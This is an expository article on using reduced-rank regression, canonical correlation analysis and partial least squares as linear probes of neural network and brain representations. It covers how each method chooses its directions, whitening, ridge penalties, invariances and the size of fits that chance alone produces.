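# Reduced-rank regression and canonical correlation as probes of neural network representations

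## What does it mean to probe a network by fitting its activations to targets?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal values carry. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the values that one layer produces, and fits a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict a quantity such as the identity of a speaker or the grammatical category of a word from those values. If the probe predicts the quantity well for inputs that weren't used to fit it, the layer carries information about that quantity.

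Reduced-rank regression (RRR), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and partial least squares (PLS) are statistical methods that predate today's neural networks, and researchers now use them as probes. They are linear, so they work only with weighted sums of a layer's values. They also use only a small number of these sums, so the result describes a few directions in the layer's activity as well as giving a prediction.

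### Two tables

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked several language models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state. Heinzerling and Inui recorded the hidden state at the last token of the person's name. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is the first position where the hidden state can depend on the whole name.

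In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, that list has 5,120 numbers, one for each unit of the layer. A thousand people give a table of activations, X, with 1,000 rows and 5,120 columns. The targets, Y, form a second table with the same people in the same order. Here Y has one column, the birth year. Death year would add a second, and some studies have targets with hundreds of columns.

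The variance of a column is the average squared difference between its values and their mean. The covariance of two columns is the average product of their differences from their means, so a unit has positive covariance with birth year if it tends to be above its average for people born later than average. Covariance depends on the scale of measurement, so it shrinks tenfold if birth years are counted in decades. Correlation removes the scale by dividing the covariance by the square roots of the two variances, which gives a number between −1 and 1. A unit whose values barely change from person to person can therefore have a high correlation with birth year but a tiny covariance. PLS maximises covariance and CCA maximises correlation, so the two methods can pick out different parts of the same layer.

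### Fitting and checking

Ordinary least squares predicts the birth year as a weighted sum of the 5,120 activations, with the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. If every column has mean zero, the best weights are W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, one column of weights for each column of targets. The usual measure of success is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the targets from their mean).

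Suppose three people were born in 1900, 1920 and 1940, and the probe predicts 1905, 1920 and 1935. The squared errors add up to 50 and the squared distances from the mean birth year add up to 800, so R² is 1 − 50/800, or about 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that predicts the average year for everyone scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

With 1,000 people and 5,120 columns, though, the formula fails because the weights outnumber the people and the inverse does not exist. Infinitely many sets of weights reproduce every birth year exactly, and other sets would do the same for the people's telephone numbers. An R² of 1 on the people used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the activations encode birth year, so researchers judge a probe by its held-out fit, the R² on people they set aside before fitting.

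The rule covers choices as well as weights. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one that scores best on the test people has used those people for fitting. Heinzerling and Inui avoided this by choosing their layer on a separate development set. The number of directions is another choice. In *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, Wu and Pillow (2025) fitted RRR to recordings from two areas of primate visual cortex. The held-out R² rose up to four directions and then declined, because the later directions fitted noise.

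### Why a few directions

Overfitting is one reason not to stop at a full regression. Another is that many of a layer's columns are correlated with one another. If two units rise and fall together, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give nearly the same predictions as weights of 3 and −2, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. The individual weights are then a poor guide to which units matter. Penalizing large weights, as ridge regression does, makes them more stable. But the regression is still hard to interpret when the targets have many columns, because each column gets its own set of weights. For example, *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) used one data set of recordings from 1,330 electrodes in the brains of people listening to a podcast. A full regression from a language model's activations to those electrodes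 would return at least 1,330 sets of weights.

Geometrically, each person in the birth-year example is a point in a space with 5,120 axes. A set of weights defines a direction in that space, and the weighted sum is the person's score along it. All the combinations of a few directions make up a subspace, such as a plane for two directions. Wu and Pillow illustrate this with three input neurons and four output neurons. If the map from inputs to outputs has rank 2, it uses only two independent directions in the input space. These directions define a plane, and moving the input at right angles to it changes none of the four predictions.

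The most familiar way to find a few directions is principal component analysis (PCA), which picks those along which the activations vary most. PCA doesn't use the targets. Heinzerling and Inui decided against it because the largest variation among the hidden states of names may have little to do with birth years. Paris and Finn found that, on the podcast data, RRR needed about 20 dimensions on average to come within one per cent of its best prediction of the brain recordings, while PCA generally needed hundreds.

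RRR, PLS and CCA all use the targets to choose the directions. RRR finds the map of limited rank with the smallest squared error. PLS finds directions whose scores have the greatest covariance with the targets, then regresses on those scores. CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each table, whose scores correlate most. CCA does not distinguish inputs from outputs, so swapping the tables leaves the result unchanged, as Wang, Smallwood and colleagues (2018) point out in *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack*.

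### Origins

CCA is the oldest of the three. Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, wanted to compare people's scores on mental tests with their physical measurements, and to find how many independent relations connected the two sets. *Asymptotic theory for maximum likelihood estimates in reduced-rank multivariate generalised linear models* (2017) traces RRR to Anderson, who in 1951 derived a test of whether the matrix of regression weights has a given rank, and Izenman, who in 1975 worked out how the estimated weights behave in large samples and connected the method to PCA and correlation analysis. The Swedish statistician Herman Wold introduced PLS and in 1966 published an algorithm for it that is still in use. The method was taken up mainly in chemistry. When Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) applied CCA to the layers of image classifiers in *SVCCA*, they wrote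 that nobody had yet used it to compare deep representations, although neuroscientists had used it to compare modelled with measured brain activity.

### Four kinds of target

The meaning of a good fit depends on where Y comes from. The most common targets are external labels, which the researcher supplies, such as birth years from an encyclopedia or the names of the speakers in a set of recordings. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to wav2vec2, a speech model, and recovered the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. A high score shows that information is available, but not how much of the model's activity it accounts for, so Shen and colleagues reject the inference that speaker information accounts for more of the activity than sound information does.

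A second possibility is to use the model's own answers as targets, as Heinzerling and Inui did. If Llama 2 gives the wrong year for someone, the wrong year goes into Y. The probe then predicts what the model will state, whether or not it is true. With encyclopedia dates as targets, the model's mistakes would count as noise. We should expect some relation between the activations and the model's answers, because the later layers compute the answers partly from these activations. It remains an open question whether that relation is linear and whether a few directions capture it.

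The targets can also be activations from another network or from elsewhere in the same one. Raghu and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starting points, different layers of one network, and the same layer at different stages of training. Each column of Y then holds one unit's responses to every input in the data set. Nobody has labelled these columns, so a high correlation shows that two layers have something in common but not what it is.

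Brain recordings, the fourth kind, are also unlabelled, and they reflect measurement noise and everything else that affected the person in the scanner. Paris and Finn found that 1–3% of a language model's dimensions were enough to match the predictions of the full regression. They leave open whether this is because the model and the brain share so little or because the recordings contain so little signal.

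### Decodable, specific, used

When a probe succeeds, researchers often write that the network "encodes" the property. Heinzerling and Inui explain in a footnote that they mean only that the property can be easily extracted. Others mean much more, and researchers use the word for at least three claims.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe predicts it on held-out inputs better than chance. Even this depends partly on the probe. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability relative to a family of probes and a tolerance for error, because a more flexible probe may capture a curved relation that every linear probe misses.

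A stronger claim is that the subspace is specific, meaning that it carries the named property and not just something correlated with it. First names go in and out of fashion, so a probe could predict birth years fairly well from how old-fashioned a name is. Shen and colleagues describe the same problem for grammar. Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may succeed by identifying the word. In a particularly clear case, Paris and Finn found that the loudness of speech was easier to decode from the RRR subspace than from a PCA subspace of equal size, even though the language model had received only a written transcript. The RRR subspace probably carries features of the wording that correlate with loudness.

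A researcher can test for specificity by changing the property while holding fixed whatever usually varies with it. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their linear probe estimated how much of the task remained, with an R² of 0.95. They then kept the images the same but changed the instruction from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there. The robot had made no progress with the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed, so it had apparently been tracking the images alone. A second probe, also trained on swapped instructions, responded to the change, but its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33. Part of that drop came from rough labels for the swapped cases and from the use of a deeper layer, so it is not a precise measure of how much the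 first probe's accuracy depended on ignoring the instruction.

The third claim is that the network uses the subspace, meaning that its contents affect the output in the way that the property should. Decodability does not imply this. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* states formally that a probe can read a property from a representation even when a classifier's output is the same for every value of the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes experiments on synthetic tasks in which models encoded properties that the task did not require. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions that this can happen when information is left over from earlier processing and no later step uses it.

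A direct test of whether a network uses the information a probe finds is to change the activations and observe the output. When Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the robot model's activations along their first probe's direction, the estimates of progress at later layers did not change, and the actions did not become more like those from later in the task. This is evidence against using that direction to control the model. The model might still use information about progress carried along other directions.

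Researchers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include use. The philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 that a system represents a feature only if it uses the information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every representation to a task, which makes claims about what a system represents much less general.

### Directions found by search

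RRR, CCA and PLS all search through every possible direction and select one for its fit, so a good fit is expected. If a researcher had picked a direction in advance, perhaps from earlier work on another data set, and scores along it correlated at 0.9 with birth year, that would be strong evidence about the direction. The same correlation is weaker evidence when the method chose the direction because it fit well.

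Testing on held-out data can show whether the relation holds for new people, but not whether the network organises its activity along the direction. A layer might have separate directions for nationality, occupation and the style of a name, but none for birth year. A weighted sum of the three would still predict birth year, even for new people, because footballers with fashionable names tend to be young in any sample. That weighted sum is itself a direction, so the method would return it, and a researcher could easily label it the birth-year direction. With a single column of targets, every linear prediction is a score along one direction, so such a direction exists in any layer from which birth year is linearly predictable.

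A linear probe cannot do elaborate computation of its own, but it can still add up nationality, occupation and name style, so it may find a feature that the network does not use. Some researchers have nevertheless treated its simplicity as a safeguard. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, quotes their argument that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use, whereas a linear one reveals features that it does. Neuroscientists face a similar problem of interpretation when they fit RRR between two brain areas and call the result a "communication subspace". Wu and Pillow consider the term misleading, because a third area that feeds both would produce the same fit, and so would signals travelling in the opposite direction.

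## How does each method choose its subspace?

RRR, CCA and PLS each find a direction u in activation space and a direction v in target space whose scores, Xu and Yv, are strongly related. They measure the strength of that relation differently, so they can return different subspaces from the same data, and collecting more data does not remove the difference.

### An example with three units

Suppose a layer has three units, a, b and c, whose activations are uncorrelated. There are also three uncorrelated targets, one for each unit. Each unit is correlated only with its own target, at 0.9 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.3 for c. The activations of a and b have a standard deviation of 1, and those of c have a standard deviation of 10. The targets for a, b and c have standard deviations of 1, 4 and 2.

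The best single direction here is always one of the three units. CCA ranks the units by their correlation with the target. RRR ranks them by that correlation times the standard deviation of the target, and PLS ranks them by the correlation times the standard deviations of both the unit and the target.

| Unit | CCA: correlation | RRR: correlation × target SD | PLS: correlation × both SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
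| a | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

So CCA picks a, RRR picks b and PLS picks c. Unit a explains 81% of its target's variance, the largest share of the three, but that variance is only 1 out of a total of 21 (1 + 16 + 4), so a explains about 4% of the total. Unit b explains only a quarter of its target's variance, but that variance is 16, so b explains 19% of the total. Unit c explains less than 2% of the target variance but accounts for 98% of the variance in the layer.

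If the researcher keeps two directions, CCA and RRR both return the plane spanned by a and b, while PLS returns the plane spanned by b and c. With three directions, every method keeps the whole layer. The choice of method therefore matters most when the researcher keeps only a few directions, which is usually why researchers use these methods.

### The singular value decomposition

The calculation behind all three methods is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix A as a sum of terms of rank 1:

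A = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of v₁, v₂, …. The singular values s₁, s₂, … are nonnegative and in decreasing order. If u and v have length 1, the largest possible value of uᵀAv is s₁, reached at u = u₁ and v = v₁. The sum of the first r terms is the rank-r matrix closest to A, meaning that it has the smallest sum of squared differences from A's entries.

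From here on, every column of X and Y has mean zero. Dividing XᵀY by the number of inputs then gives the covariances between units and targets, and dividing XᵀX and YᵀY by the same number gives the covariances among units and among targets. The division doesn't change the directions, so most formulas below omit it.

### Reduced-rank regression

RRR finds the weight matrix B of rank at most r that minimises the squared error ‖Y − XB‖², summed over all inputs and targets. Such a matrix can be written as B = UVᵀ, where the r columns of U are weights on the units and the r columns of V are weights on the targets. Each input's row of XU contains r scores, and the prediction for each target is a linear combination of those scores.

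Wu and Pillow explain the solution as two projections. The first is ordinary least squares, with weights W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY and fitted targets Ŷ = XW. The errors Y − Ŷ are uncorrelated with every unit, since otherwise a change in that unit's weight would make them smaller. The squared error of any other B therefore splits into two parts with no cross term:

‖Y − XB‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XB‖².

The first part is the same for every B, so the best B is the one whose predictions come closest to the least-squares predictions.

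The second step is to approximate Ŷ by a table of rank r. The closest one is the projection of Ŷ onto its first r principal directions, the directions in target space along which the fitted targets vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix V, the approximation is ŶVVᵀ = XWVVᵀ. This is already a linear function of the activations, so the solution is

B = WVVᵀ,

and the columns of WV are the r directions in activation space.

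RRR is therefore a full regression followed by PCA of its predictions. Variation in the targets that the activations cannot predict does not affect the PCA, unless overfitting has introduced some of it into the predictions. One decomposition gives the solution for every rank, and each subspace contains all the smaller ones. If the activations serve as their own targets, Ŷ equals X and RRR gives the same subspace as PCA. *Nonlinear Multiple Response Regression and Learning of Latent Spaces* (Tian, Wu and Feng, 2025) uses this connection as the starting point for a nonlinear method.

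RRR chooses the rank-r weights that give the closest predictions. Keeping the first r terms of the SVD of the weights W is simpler, but it gives the closest matrix to W, which can lead to worse predictions. In an example from Wu and Pillow, two input neurons drive two output neurons. The first input has weights twice as large as the second, but the second has nine times the variance. Truncating the SVD keeps the first input because its weights are larger. RRR keeps the second because it contributes more variance to the predictions. Each input's contribution is its variance times the square of its weight, which is 1 × 4 for the first input and 9 × 1 for the second.

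Truncation also depends on how the activations are scaled. In the three-unit example, the least-squares weights of a, b and c are 0.9, 2.0 and 0.06, and truncation keeps b, as RRR does. If we divide a's activations by ten, its weight grows to 9 and truncation keeps a instead, although the least-squares predictions are the same.

The two procedures agree when the activations have equal variance in every direction. Given enough data, they also agree when the true map has rank r, because truncation then removes only noise. In *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions*, Donnat and Tuzhilina (2024) use this in an algorithm that truncates least-squares weights and still converges to the right subspace.

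### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA maximises the correlation between the two scores,

corr(Xu, Yv) = uᵀXᵀYv / √(uᵀXᵀXu · vᵀYᵀYv).

The lengths of u and v make no difference, because they cancel. What makes the problem awkward is the denominator, which depends on how much the scores vary. Whitening removes it. Multiplying X by (XᵀX)^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root of XᵀX, gives a table whose columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the inputs formed an elongated cloud in activation space, they now form a round one. After the same treatment of Y, all directions of length 1 have scores with the same variance, so the largest covariance is also the largest correlation. The problem is now to maximise pᵀTq over vectors p and q of length 1, where

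T = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2).

The solution is the first pair of singular vectors of T, and the first singular value is the correlation. Multiplying p by (XᵀX)^(−1/2) gives the direction u for the original activations. Later singular vectors give further pairs, up to as many pairs in total as the narrower table has columns, and each pair's scores are uncorrelated with those of the earlier pairs. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024), in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*, set out this equivalence and call the singular values the canonical correlations.

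Whitening gives a direction along which a layer's activations hardly vary the same variance as the layer's dominant direction. Wu and Pillow point out that a CCA direction can therefore correlate highly with the outputs and still explain very little of their variance, as unit a does in the example. Researchers who compare networks have tried to reduce this problem by discarding the low-variance directions before applying CCA (SVCCA) or by giving less weight to canonical pairs that account for little of the activity (projection weighting).

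### Partial least squares

PLS maximises the covariance uᵀXᵀYv, with u and v of length 1. The length has to be fixed because doubling u would double the covariance. The first directions are the first singular vectors of XᵀY. PLS does not whiten the data, so a direction with a lot of variance can come first even if its correlation is modest.

Two common procedures for choosing the directions after the first are both called PLS. One keeps the first r singular vectors of XᵀY. The other, which most people run when they fit a PLS regression, extracts one component at a time with an iterative algorithm called NIPALS. *Cross decomposition*, in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes the steps for regression as follows.

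1. Start with a guess for v. Compute u = XᵀYv and rescale it to length 1, then compute v = YᵀXu, and alternate until neither direction changes. Each round stretches the vector most along the first singular direction, so the procedure converges to it.
2. Compute the score of every input, t = Xu.
3. Regress each column of X on t and subtract the fitted part. Do the same for each column of Y. This step is called deflation.
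4. Return to the first step with what remains of X and Y.

The last stage is to predict the targets from the scores by least squares. After deflation, no unit is correlated with t, so the next score is also uncorrelated with it. In contrast, scores along the singular vectors of XᵀY may be correlated, even though the vectors are orthogonal.

The two procedures always share the first component but generally differ from the second on, although they agree on every component in the three-unit example. A single SVD of XᵀY yields no more components than there are targets, so it gives only one for birth year. PLS regression can continue up to the number of units or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. When a paper reports "ten PLS components" for a single property, the researchers must have used PLS regression.

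PLS began as an algorithm, and statisticians only later worked out what it optimises. According to *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (2023), de Jong showed in 1993 that, when there is one target, each NIPALS component has the greatest covariance with the target among all scores uncorrelated with the earlier components.

### How whitening connects the methods

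In *Generalized eigen, singular value, and partial least squares decompositions*, Beaton (2020) treats PLS, RRR, and CCA as the same SVD-based calculation, differing only in which tables they whiten. PLS whitens neither table, RRR whitens the activations X using the inverse of XᵀX as the weight, and CCA whitens both tables in this way.

| Method | Matrix to decompose | What the first pair of directions maximises |
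|---|---|---|
| PLS | XᵀY | correlation × SD of Xu × SD of Yv |
| RRR | (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY | correlation × SD of Yv |
| CCA | (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2) | correlation |

For PLS and RRR, v has length 1, and for PLS so does u. The RRR row gives the same solution as the derivation above. Multiplying the transpose of the matrix in that row by the matrix itself gives YᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, which equals ŶᵀŶ, so the vectors v are the principal directions of the fitted targets.

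The table omits the case where only the targets are whitened. This is RRR in the opposite direction, with the targets predicting the activations. In the example, it ranks the units by correlation times activation SD. These products are 0.9, 0.5 and 3.0, so it picks c. A researcher who predicts labels from activations and one who predicts activations from labels can therefore get different subspaces from RRR, though they would get the same one from CCA.

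The table also shows that RRR becomes CCA if we whiten the targets first, because the matrix to decompose is then T. Donnat and Tuzhilina prove this as a lemma and credit the connection to earlier work by Izenman and De la Torre. They use it because in many studies one data matrix is much wider than the other, such as tens of thousands of measurements from brain images against a few behavioural scores. Recasting CCA as a regression lets them constrain only the wide matrix, using existing regression penalties. Probing a layer of 5,120 units with a handful of labels involves the same imbalance.

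Whitening the targets is equivalent to weighting the squared errors by the inverse of the targets' covariance. In the example, this means dividing each target by its standard deviation. The variance explained by a, b and c changes from 0.81, 4.0 and 0.36 to 0.81, 0.25 and 0.09, so a now comes first. RRR adds up the variance explained in each direction, while CCA adds up the fraction explained.

The better choice depends on whether the targets' scale is meaningful. If the targets are birth year in years and height in metres, their relative variances depend on the arbitrary choice of units, and plain RRR will concentrate on birth year. If they are electrodes that all record voltage, a larger variance may reflect a stronger signal or more noise. For targets like these, Wu and Pillow suggest weighting the errors by the inverse covariance of the noise. On the recordings from visual cortex, with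 111 neurons in one area and 37 in the other, this weighting predicted held-out activity better than standard RRR at every rank above 3.

Weighting by noise selects the same subspace of the activations as CCA if the noise covariance is estimated from the residuals of the full regression. The covariance of the targets is the sum of the fitted and residual covariances, so ranking target directions by their ratio of fitted to residual variance gives the same order as ranking them by their ratio of fitted to total variance.

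### Ridge penalties

RRR and CCA both invert XᵀX, so like ordinary regression, they can fail or become unstable when the units outnumber the inputs or are strongly correlated. The oldest remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a constant to the variance in every direction before the inversion. This has little effect on directions with large variance, but it reduces how much the inversion amplifies directions with very little variance.

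The penalty also changes what the method looks for. Wells and colleagues write ridge CCA so that this is easy to see. In place of the covariance matrix S of each table, they use

(1 − κ)S + κI,

where I is the identity matrix and κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 this is CCA. At κ = 1 the covariance matrices have disappeared, there is no whitening, and the method is PLS. *Pyrcca* (2015), which describes a Python package for CCA, makes the same point about a penalty without an upper limit: PLS is what CCA becomes when the penalty is much larger than the covariances.

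In the three-unit example, with the same κ for both tables, each unit's criterion is its covariance with its target divided by the square root of the product of the two adjusted variances. Unit a stays at 0.9 because its variances are 1, which the adjustment leaves unchanged. As κ increases, the values for b and c rise from 0.5 and 0.3 towards 2.0 and 6.0. CCA picks a until κ reaches about 0.74, then b until about 0.77, and c after that. A researcher who tunes the penalty may therefore get a quite different direction after a small change in κ, and reporting only that a study used "CCA" doesn't specify what it maximised.

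RRR with a ridge penalty on the activations moves towards PLS as well. The least-squares weights become (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, and the directions v are the leading eigenvectors of

YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

When λ is very large, the inverse is nearly a multiple of the identity. What remains is YᵀXXᵀY, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of XᵀY. In the example, RRR switches from b to c once the penalty adds more than about 11.4 to each unit's variance. (Wu and Pillow's main text gives a slightly different recipe, PCA of the ridge predictions. In general it matches the solution in their appendix only when λ is zero.)

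The penalty can improve prediction a good deal. On the same recordings from visual cortex, ridge RRR predicted held-out activity better than standard RRR at every rank. Its fit kept improving up to seven directions, compared with four for standard RRR. Wu and Pillow conclude that the penalty recovered directions that noise would otherwise have hidden.

### A single target

Many probes have only one target, such as birth year, and RRR and CCA then both reduce to ordinary regression. In RRR, the weight matrix W has a single column, so its rank is at most 1 and the limit on rank has no effect. In CCA, v is a single number, and the direction u that maximises the correlation between Xu and the target y is the vector of least-squares weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, up to scale.

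The first PLS direction is proportional to Xᵀy, as Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) note when comparing PLS with least squares in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*. Each unit's weight is therefore proportional to its own covariance with the target, regardless of the other units.

Suppose two units and a target all have variance 1. The units correlate at 0.8 with each other, and at 0.6 and 0.3 with the target. PLS gives both units a positive weight, in the ratio 2 to 1. The least-squares weights are 1 and −0.5. The second unit gets a negative weight because it is less correlated with the target than we would expect from its similarity to the first. Subtracting it removes some of the first unit's variation that is unrelated to the target. Least squares reaches an R² of 0.45, and one PLS component reaches 0.27.

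A second component closes the gap here, since two directions span the whole of a two-unit layer. In larger layers, the first K components span the same subspace as the vectors

Xᵀy, (XᵀX)Xᵀy, (XᵀX)²Xᵀy, …,

up to the Kth. PLS then predicts the target by least squares within this subspace, and with more components its predictions approach those of ordinary regression. How quickly they do so depends on the correlations among the units as well as on the target, so the number of components needs care in interpretation.

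The first PLS weights describe which units vary with the target, while regression weights are chosen to give the best prediction, so a difference between them isn't necessarily a defect in PLS. A unit can have a large regression weight purely because it cancels noise in another unit. CCA can also show which units vary with the target, through its loadings. Wells and colleagues distinguish a direction u from its loadings XᵀXu, which give the covariance of each unit with the score. For a single target, the CCA loadings are proportional to Xᵀy, which is the first PLS direction. The loadings are therefore better than the weights for identifying which units carry birth year, but the weights u are needed to compute the score on new inputs.

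### What each method is invariant to

A method is invariant to a transformation of the data if applying the transformation first doesn't change the method's scores or predictions. Three kinds of transformation matter here. A rotation turns the axes and leaves lengths and angles unchanged. Rescaling multiplies each column by its own nonzero constant. An invertible linear transformation is any linear transformation that another one can undo, including rotations and rescalings.

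| Method | Activations: rotation | Activations: rescaling | Activations: any invertible | Targets: rotation | Targets: rescaling | Targets: any invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| PLS on standardised columns | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| RRR | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The entries follow from the objectives. RRR and CCA depend on the activations only through the scores Xu. An invertible transformation leaves the same scores available with different weights, so the best scores don't change. PLS also requires u to have length 1, and only rotations preserve length. On the target side, RRR sums squared errors, which also stay the same only under rotation. A ridge penalty depends on the length of the weights, so adding one makes RRR and CCA invariant only to rotation on the penalized side.

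Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, add that there is no middle ground. A measure that is invariant to both rotation and the rescaling of columns must be invariant to every invertible transformation, because the SVD breaks any such transformation down into a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation. (Rotation here includes reflection.)

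Standardising the activations, or dividing each column by its standard deviation, makes PLS independent of the scale of each unit. But the result then depends on which axes the units define, so rotating the activations before standardising them changes it. Standardising the activations has no effect on RRR or CCA. Standardising the targets has no effect on CCA, but it makes RRR give each target equal weight.

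In the example, the units are uncorrelated with one another, and so are the targets. Standardising both tables therefore leaves only the correlations between units and targets, and all three methods pick a. Standardising only the activations makes PLS pick b, while standardising only the targets leaves its choice at c. Scikit-learn's *PLSRegression* standardises both tables by default, which is easy to overlook. With this default, it would pick a in the example, even though PLS is supposed to favour covariance.

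Standardising the columns of a table does not whiten it when the columns are correlated, so the methods still disagree. *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses* (McIntosh, 2021) uses standardised columns throughout, so CCA and PLS differ only because of correlations within each table. The two methods gave comparable results when these correlations were low, but CCA became less reproducible across samples when they were high. Replacing the columns with standardised PCA scores reduces or removes the difference because the scores are uncorrelated. Units in a network layer are often strongly correlated, so the choice between CCA and PLS is likely to matter for neural representations.

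Researchers disagree about which invariance a probe of a network should have. Raghu and colleagues favoured invariance to any invertible transformation, because the next layer can compensate for it. Multiplying the activations by a matrix A and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues objected that scale affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most. Networks trained from different starting points also develop similar leading principal components, so the scale of a direction seems to reflect something about what the network has learned.

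Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. Regression or CCA is appropriate for testing whether later layers could read a property from this one, because the scale of the direction mostly doesn't matter for that. Scale is essential for judging whether the property makes up a large part of the layer's activity, but PLS gives only a rough answer because it combines variance and correlation in a single number. In the example, unit c came first because the layer varies so much along it, although c predicts its target poorly.

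### The axes within the subspace

RRR determines a subspace but not the axes within it. The weight matrix is a product UVᵀ, and for any invertible matrix L we can replace U by UL and V by V(L⁻¹)ᵀ without changing the product. Both versions make the same predictions, so they fit any dataset equally well.

For example, birth and death years are strongly correlated, since people born later mostly die later. If their fitted values have about the same variance, the first principal direction is close to the sum of the two years and the second is close to the difference. RRR would then return one component for the era a person lived in and another for the length of their life. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives one component for birth year and one for death year. Both pairs span the same plane and predict both years equally well, so an "era" component found this way would not be evidence that the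 network stores era and lifespan rather than two dates.

Software has to return particular axes, so it chooses them by convention. For RRR, Wu and Pillow require the columns of V to be orthonormal and the columns of U to be orthogonal and in order of decreasing length. This fixes the axes up to sign, unless two columns of U have the same length. CCA orders its pairs by correlation and PLS extracts its components by covariance, which again fixes the axes unless there are ties. But these rules come from the method, so it would be a coincidence if the resulting axes matched the variables the network uses.

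If two canonical correlations are almost equal, a slightly different sample can rotate the two directions a long way within their plane while barely moving the plane itself. In simulations based on gut bacteria data, Wells and colleagues found that subspaces were easier to estimate than individual pairs of directions, and that very different weights could produce very similar subspaces of scores. They advise looking closely only at the parts of a result that stay stable when the sample or the penalty changes. For a probe, this means comparing subspaces between samples before naming any single component.

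Researchers may also rotate the axes to make them easier to interpret. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki do this with PLS components that predict ratings from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They use varimax, a rotation designed to give each axis large loadings on a few words and small ones on the rest. They prove that refitting the final regression to the rotated scores leaves the held-out predictions unchanged, so any test of the subspace as a whole remains valid. But a rotated axis with a clear theme may still contribute nothing to the prediction, so claims about an individual axis need separate evidence.

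## How good a fit would chance alone produce?

RRR, CCA and PLS select directions that fit the data well, so they find some association even when the activations and targets are unrelated. The strength of this chance association depends mainly on the number of columns in the tables relative to the number of inputs, and we can calculate it in simple cases.

### One random target

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and we record their activations on 1,000 inputs. A target minus its mean is a list of 1,000 numbers that add up to zero, so it is a point in a 999-dimensional space. Each unit's activations, minus their mean, are a point in the same space. The 4,096 units normally span the whole space, so least squares can fit any target exactly, even a random one.

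With fewer columns than inputs, chance no longer produces a perfect fit, but it still produces a partial one. If there are 100 columns and 1,000 inputs, a random target has no preferred direction in the 999-dimensional space, so each dimension holds on average 1/999 of its squared length. Least squares captures the part that lies in the 100 dimensions the columns span, so the expected in-sample R² is 100/999, or about 0.10. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 between the predictions and the target. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) gives the full distribution for normally distributed data, under which R² falls between about 0.07 and 0.13 in 95% of samples.

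On new inputs, the same weights do worse than predicting the mean for every input, because their predictions vary in ways unrelated to the target, which adds error. If the activations are normally distributed, the expected held-out R² is about −100/899, or −0.11. The activations actually explain none of the target, so the in-sample R² is too high and the held-out R² too low by about the same amount.

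### Two unrelated tables

When there are several targets, CCA can also choose among combinations of targets, and the chance fit is larger. Write a for the number of activation columns divided by the number of inputs, and b for the number of target columns divided by the number of inputs. Wachter showed in 1980 that if all three numbers are large and the tables are unrelated, the squared canonical correlations spread out over an interval whose upper edge is

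λ₊ = (√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))².

With 100 columns on each side and 1,000 inputs, a and b are both 0.1. Each square root is √0.09 = 0.3, so λ₊ is (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36 and the largest correlation is near 0.6. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

| Activation columns | Target columns | Inputs | Largest correlation expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.41 |
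| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.20 |

These values also vary little between samples. In the second row, the largest correlation varies by only about 0.01, so a researcher who repeated the study with new inputs would get nearly the same number. Bykhovskaya and Gorin use the result to warn practitioners that large sample correlations do not imply that two data sets are related.

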